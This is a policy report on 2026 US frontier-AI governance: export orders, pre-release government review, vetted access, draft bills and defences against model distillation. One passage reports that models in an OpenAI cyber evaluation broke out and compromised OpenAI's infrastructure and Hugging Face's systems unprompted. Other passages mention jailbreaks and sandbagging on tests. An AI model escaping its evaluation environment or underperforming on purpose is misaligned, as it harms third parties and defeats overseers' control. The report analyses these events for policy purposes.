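Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said it was CAISI's responsibility. He did not reconcile this with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the safeguards.

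Kessler also said that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That explains how the Commerce Department could act within days, but it does not fully answer the four House members, who had asked about the separate process for emerging technologies, which the letter cited as its second legal ground.

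Two Democrats on the committee objected to the method. Pramila Jayapal was concerned about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

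Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's review process. That process is formally voluntary, but his answer suggests that a developer that declined would risk receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

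In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in statute, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the order met none of these conditions. The company complied with the order, negotiated and never challenged it in court.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It used Fable 5 to develop its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary ruling to block its enforcement. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because, it said, it could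 not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

Legion argued in its complaint that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes. Legion also said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared a precedent that the government could use against other developers such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic was not a party to the case and responded publicly by thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

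Legion dropped the suit after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court did not decide that question or whether access to a model is an export. If Commerce sends another developer a similar letter, the developer or its customers will have to bring a new case, and they will again have little time to win it before negotiations make it moot.

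## Government review and vetted access before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to seek export licences. The executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can let the government examine their most capable models before any other outsider uses them. Officials also help choose the first outside users. Developers can legally decline to take part, but after June 2026 those that did had reason to fear a similar export order.

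On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the AI executive order. According to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead. He signed the revised order on 2 June.

### What the order provides

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to prepare a process with four steps:

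1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
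4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer's partners get access to the model. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last, so a developer that gave officials access on 1 March could give its partners access on 31 March and release the model to the public weeks or months later.

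The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

Early access is meant to help defenders fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. The order directs CISA to make covered models available, where appropriate, to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that confirms software flaws and coordinates repairs. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 fiscal year. It adds that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract hackers.

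The order also provides that nothing in its section on model review authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The June order against Anthropic therefore did not contradict the text of Executive Order 14409, even though it had much the same effect as what the first clause seemed to rule out.

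### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

After officials met leading technology companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. Limiting the exemption to American models would make little practical difference, since the US government cannot make Chinese developers take part in a voluntary review.

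The exemption is reasonable while open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, as they did by six to seven months in Epoch AI's October estimate. It would be much harder to defend if an open model reached the NSA's threshold. A developer can withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. That suggests open models need review before release more than closed ones do.

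In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read it were large, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

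By December the administration's public work on AI safety centred instead on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies had signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, and as a move away from the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and officials agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027.

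The accord covers some dangers that the cyber test leaves out, including biological and chemical threats. But each company hires its own auditor under the accord, whereas government specialists examine the model under the June order. The accord did not repeal the order, so a developer can be subject to both.

### How developers vet early users

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began before the order, is the clearest example of vetted access. Its partners get a model without the usual safeguards against helping with hacking. A bank's security team can ask the model to attack the bank's own systems, which a model for the general public might refuse to do.

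- **Who qualifies.** Anthropic chose the first partners, and the Commerce Department approved those that regained access in late June. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found no published criteria for getting onto the list of roughly 100 approved organisations.
- **Identity.** Under the June approvals, Anthropic needed to know which institution was using the model, but not each employee's nationality.
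- **Records.** Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic.
- **Misuse.** The model stays on servers that the partner does not control, so Anthropic can cut off access.

These measures work best against a partner that misuses the model openly or in a hurry. If someone stole an engineer's login and worked slowly for two months before Anthropic discovered the theft, the company would have records of only the second month. Cutting off access also does nothing about software flaws that the intruder has already found.

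OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages during the summer. De Mooy describes a two-week gated rollout and counts it among the results of informal government pressure. She argues that the rollout exposed gaps in the order, which does not define when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. A staged release only delays access for everyone outside the first group, while Glasswing gives its partners abilities that the general public may never get.

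OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by function. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Unvetted users can therefore use the model for most purposes, and OpenAI has to vet only the people who want the dangerous functions. But the public version still contains those functions behind its safeguards, so a successful jailbreak could give an unvetted user some of them.

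*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. At that rate, a service that needs 10,000 chips to answer its users would need another 2,000 for monitoring. Concentrating the closest monitoring on a small group of vetted users would take much less computing power.

Vetting users does not address what the model does on its own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke out of an internal cyber evaluation run with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A trusted partner that runs a model with reduced safeguards takes a similar risk, so it needs to isolate the model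 as well as vet its staff. A small utility is likely to be worse at isolating the model than OpenAI was.

### Whether the scheme is in effect a licence

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Congressional Research Service describes it as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. Both descriptions have some support. The order gives the government no power to block a release, but other laws may let it punish a developer that refuses to cooperate.

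A developer deciding whether to take part would weigh the burden of the review against the risk of refusing it. The review takes at most 30 days, which the developer can use to finish its own tests. If it declines, the Commerce Department might send it a letter like the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made that link before Congress in July. De Mooy concludes that developers probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them.

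The threat, however, depends on the disputed claim that answering a foreign user's question is an export, which no court has decided. A developer with enough money and patience might challenge an order and win. The threat is weaker still against a company that publishes its weights, because the EAR generally exclude published software and technology. The review works much like a licence for a large American company that sells access to a closed model around the world, as long as the company believes the threat, but not for open-weight or foreign developers.

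The scheme also lacks some of the protections that a licence applicant normally has. BIS publishes its standards for reviewing chip licence applications, and an exporter can calculate from a datasheet whether it needs to apply. Under the order, a developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it learns whether its model is covered, and it has no published right to a written explanation or an appeal. In these respects, an openly mandatory licence could be fairer to developers than the voluntary scheme.

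### The government's reasons, and the objections

The main reason to review models early is that the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in selling to defenders, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders can find and fix weaknesses before such abilities become widely available. De Mooy, one of the framework's most detailed critics, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle.

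Some secrecy is defensible too. Foreign intelligence agencies would learn from a published test which attacks worry American officials, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the tested tasks. Officials could avoid both problems and still disclose how long a review lasts, how many models they have examined and what they decided. De Mooy proposes publishing these facts and the general abilities that trigger a review, while keeping the technical findings classified. Export officials have long taken a similar approach to encryption, publishing the key lengths at which it came under control without revealing how they assessed it.

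She separately objects to the power to choose early users, which she calls an industrial policy without accountability. A bank on the list can repair its systems and learn to use the model before its competitors have seen it. The order names rural hospitals and community banks among the organisations that should benefit, but there are thousands of them and only about 100 places on the list. Smaller firms and independent researchers also have less opportunity to lobby for a place. None of this shows that officials have favoured their friends, but without criteria, an organisation left off the list cannot tell whether they have.

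The framework may also leave out allied governments. Conner asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain has no obvious remedy. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, so the United States could lose useful help by excluding the institute.

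Others consider the order too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer could decline to take part, or officials could define covered models too narrowly. This criticism is compatible with the complaints about discretion, since officials could put heavy pressure on a company that has displeased them and still miss a dangerous model from another.

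### Published thresholds

The simplest public alternative is a compute threshold that developers can check in advance. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure as the Diffusion Rule. Developers above it would face transparency duties, independent audits and security testing. A company planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would know months ahead that the bill covered it.

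De Mooy favours a compute threshold as a first screen but not as a definition of danger, because a developer can stay just below it, better algorithms get more ability from each operation, and a small amount of later training can change what a model can do. She would combine the threshold with tests for dangerous abilities and a fixed deadline, after which the developer could release the model if the government had not acted. Officials who wanted a longer restriction would have to name the law that allowed it and give their reasons in writing.

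Anthropic has proposed a threshold of harm instead. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the company's draft bill would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. A published threshold limits the reasons officials can give for blocking a model, but they still have to predict what the model will do. In June, Anthropic considered the bypass of Fable 5 minor, while David Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work. They could have disagreed just as sharply about whether it met the $1 billion threshold.

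### Hazard levels

In November 2026, an unsigned proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, suggested sorting models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The Energy Department already categorises nuclear facilities by hazard, and laboratories follow biosafety levels when they handle pathogens. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the AI levels together and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

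Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. They would check whether each model's safeguards suited its level and protected it from theft and misuse. The review of a model would therefore cover the security of its weights, which Executive Order 14409 largely leaves to the developer. Developers could also look up the safeguards required for a more dangerous model and build them before training it.

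The comparison with pathogens has limits. A laboratory usually knows which virus it is handling, but a developer discovers a model's abilities through testing and may miss some. Further training can also move a model to a higher level after the examiners check it. Six months is probably too short for the technical work. In a review of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors did not yet exist, and expected them to take several years to develop.

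The proposal is also vague about enforcement. It describes civil liability for companies that hide serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, but no comparable penalty for a developer that sells only to the public. It also does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release.

### The bills of December 2026

Three bills in Congress would give the government that power openly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stricter state laws in force.

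| Scheme | Who examines the model | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | None under the order |
| Hazard-level proposal | Federal examiners inside the company | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
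| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block release |

Hashim and colleagues write that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would at least replace an implied threat with a legal duty. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because its evaluators would also test models that a company uses only internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

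A law alone would not remove political discretion. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model, and that is the same office that sent the letters to Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* therefore calls for mandatory standards with penalties that do not depend on "political whims". Requiring the Secretary to give written reasons and letting companies appeal would help, but companies would also need a court or another agency that could overrule the Secretary within weeks.

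The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), legislation will be hard to enact even with Democrats in control of the new Congress, because Trump prefers "self-policing" and has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

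## Copying a model through its answers: distillation and controlled outputs

Once a developer sells public access to a model, customers can save its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. In 2026 American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. Data centre security and chip export licences do not prevent distillation, because it does not require stealing the model's weights or smuggling chips.

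A separate problem arises when a single answer contains technical information that export law already controls, such as weapons data.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to become better at repairing computer programs:

1. It collects a large set of faulty programs.
2. It sends them to a stronger "teacher" model through the ordinary interface and saves the answers.
3. It discards the answers that fail, often simply by running the code.
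4. It trains its own "student" model to give the remaining answers to the same problems.

The teacher runs on its own developer's chips, so the company copying it needs chips mainly for the last step, training the student. The largest total that Anthropic has attributed to one company is 151 million exchanges. At 1,000 tokens each, that is about 150 billion tokens. One training pass over them takes about 6 × 10²² operations for a model with 70 billion parameters. About 750 H100s could finish this in two and a half days, and a Chinese company can rent that many at one foreign site without reaching the threshold in the November 2026 rule. But the student must already be a capable model, and building that model takes far more computing power.

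A teacher can also grade the student's attempts or create practice tasks. Distillers especially want the reasoning the teacher writes before answering, because it shows the steps as well as the result.

Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

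### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

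In June Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba's AI lab had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five.

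| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The totals don't directly measure training data. Zhipu, for example, used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

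Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence. For the February cases, it compared internet addresses, data attached to requests and technical infrastructure, and other companies sometimes confirmed they had seen the same activity. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is detailed but circumstantial, and outsiders can't check the findings because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records with them.

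Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted help analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. If Anthropic is right, a military user got help from an American model without trying to, and an American company received the surveillance data.

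The US government made its own accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They believed the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

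The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and after the first versions of both DeepSeek models. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The error does not disprove the wider accusation, but it is a reason for caution about the advisory's account of which models DeepSeek distilled to train each of its own.

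The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development", according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound" and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

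### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. According to The Straits Times, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so even 150 billion would be a small part of the total. But a small set of good examples late in training can teach a particular skill, so volume alone does not show how much distillation helps. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Interconnects'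 *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged": they can be very large for a skill that a developer has no training process for, but much distillation is routine work such as refining existing data.

Tests of finished models give only indirect evidence. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Yet in the British and American tests in July, K3 was much worse than the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws, possibly because Fable 5's safeguards blocked many of the answers that would have trained K3 to hack. Moonshot also had little time, because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days before July, when Moonshot announced K3.

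GLM-5.3 is a stronger example of successful transfer. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted hacking abilities from leading American models while developing it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model so far at hacking. This does not show how much of that ability came from distillation rather than Zhipu's own work.

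Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the examples contain little about those subjects, but it did not publish figures for this effect. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over, so the student may answer requests that the teacher would refuse. However, the White House accepted in an April 2026 memo that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

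Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so fast Chinese progress is not evidence that the controls have failed. The second claim is stronger than the first, because a training pass of two and a half days on 750 H100s is easy to arrange. Chip controls do more to limit the training of the student's base model and the number of experiments its developer can run.

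### Defences and what they cost honest users

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so distillers there need false identities or middlemen. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers exploited most often. It can also demand proof of identity from an account that shows signs of resale or use in an unsupported country. Like nationality checks, these measures are more likely to stop honest users than well-prepared fronts. They also delay students and small firms and require them to hand over more personal data.

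Per-account usage limits do little against a large network of accounts. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests went through 5,380 accounts, which averaged about six requests each per day. At Alibaba's peak, 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or about one per account every 100 seconds. That rate is high for a person but ordinary for a company running automated programs. A limit strict enough to stop Moonshot would make the service useless to most paying customers.

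Developers therefore look for accounts that act together. One request to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts suggest a campaign. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, such as constant use without idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. Honest businesses can show some of these signs too, so a developer needs several before banning anyone. A ban may also help only briefly. Alibaba quickly moved to a second group of accounts after Anthropic closed the first.

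Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Claude summarises its reasoning for users, and Anthropic encrypts the full version. Under Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* policy, its API also checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged before sending the encrypted reasoning back. This check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

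This creates extra work for honest developers whose software shortens long conversations or changes the available tools partway through. They have to adapt their software or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use significantly more tokens. Users also see less of how the model reached an answer. The defence protects only the reasoning, so a distiller can still learn from final answers or use the model as a grader.

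On 12 October Anthropic reported that its newer safeguards had reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company put the false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applies to individual requests, a program that sends 5,000 a day could have up to five wrongly blocked. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since September, so honest customers may be charged for requests blocked by mistake. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the safeguards will hold. The company also can't count harvesting it fails to detect.

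More controversially, the advisory recommends altering answers for suspected distillers or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. This makes it harder for a distiller to learn what triggered the defence, and bad answers in the training data may damage the student model. But a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

Anthropic had tried something similar three months before the agencies recommended hidden changes. When it launched Fable 5, it secretly made the model less effective for some requests about developing frontier models. This caused a "huge outcry" among researchers (Willison, 2026), and Anthropic apologised within days and made the restriction visible. According to a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because users can probe visible safeguards, which therefore take longer to make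 robust.

Distillers can also move to whichever developer has the weakest defences. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's leading model. The agencies recommend that developers and cloud companies share warning signs, which would make switching harder. But unless each company checks the evidence itself, one company's mistake could cut an honest customer off from several services.

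Limiting access to vetted users may be the best way to protect the strongest models. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, the two models it restricted in this way. The restriction also prevents everyone else from using those models.

### From a White House memo to threats of sanctions

The White House memo came from Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, who sent it shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International reports that Kratsios promised to share information about foreign campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would worry Chinese developers.

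In July American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft". When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's, which suggests that officials had not yet carried out the threat.

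They would first need to decide where that line is. Breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily stealing its property, and researchers commonly use the same techniques. Chinese developers have reportedly asked their government how much collection of foreign models' answers is acceptable.

An Entity List designation would restrict a company's imports of American technology but would not close its false accounts. SenseTime was already on the list in 2022, yet Anthropic accused it of distillation four years later. Alibaba could lose more from being listed, because BIS had approved chip sales to it and the H200 rule excludes listed companies. The threat of listing weakened, however, when Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments to China in November. Financial sanctions might be more effective against a company with large foreign sales, but they would also affect customers and suppliers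 who had nothing to do with distillation.

### When an answer is itself controlled

A distiller needs many answers, most of them harmless on their own, but a developer could break export law through a single answer from its model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the law controls technical information because of its content, whether a person or a model produced it. This applies under both the EAR and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover technical data for weapons and other defence articles.

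The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an ITAR expert. It asked straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and it kept the categories secret for security reasons. The test therefore shows that the legal problem exists, but not how much the answers would help a weapons programme.

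Export rules work best when an engineer sends a known document to a known recipient, because the engineer can classify the document, check the recipient's nationality and apply for a licence before sending it. A model generates a new answer for each user, often without information about who or where the user is. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

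Classifying technical information can take an expert hours. Suppose a service gives 100 million answers a day and a filter flags one in 10,000 for review. Reviewing the 10,000 flagged answers at two hours each would take 20,000 hours, a day's work for 2,500 specialists. Users would also have to wait for answers that usually arrive in seconds.

The exceptions for public information cover only some model outputs. Text repeated from a library book is usually outside the rules, but new instructions that a model assembles from scattered facts may not be. An answer also does not count as published just because the model is open to the public, since only one user receives it. Just Security concludes that a developer that runs a closed model itself is probably the exporter. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the developer may still be liable when a user tricks the model.

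Anthropic's biology cases show why a filter can't make all these decisions. In one, a researcher used Claude to study animal venoms and design molecules based on them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could lead to harmful compounds related to export-controlled toxins. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through by design, because it targets known weapons with catastrophic potential and cannot detect a researcher's intent. Anthropic eventually banned the account for evading its regional restrictions.

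Anthropic therefore favours trusted-user programmes for advanced biology, with checks on users and their institutions and enough stored data to detect misuse. Such programmes would restore some of the information about recipients that export law assumes exporters have. But they could shut out independent researchers and would reduce users' privacy.

The problem is easier to manage inside a developer's own offices, because a developer knows its employees far better than it knows its millions of customers. Foreign employees may use unreleased models that have fewer safeguards, and a controlled answer given to them could be a deemed export. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which defence companies and universities already use. These plans combine staff screening, training, access restrictions, logs and audits.

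For public models, the article calls for guidance from BIS and the State Department focused on the most sensitive technologies. Developers would face strict expectations for those technologies and more flexible ones for the rest, instead of liability for every failure across thousands of controlled items. This is more realistic than requiring a perfect filter, but officials would still have to decide how many failures to accept for technologies such as missile guidance.

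The article also says officials should consider whether foreign models can already provide the same information, which distillation makes more likely. If Anthropic is right that a student model can gain dangerous abilities from harmless examples, a filter on the teacher model may block a controlled answer to a foreign user but still let a foreign model learn to produce it.
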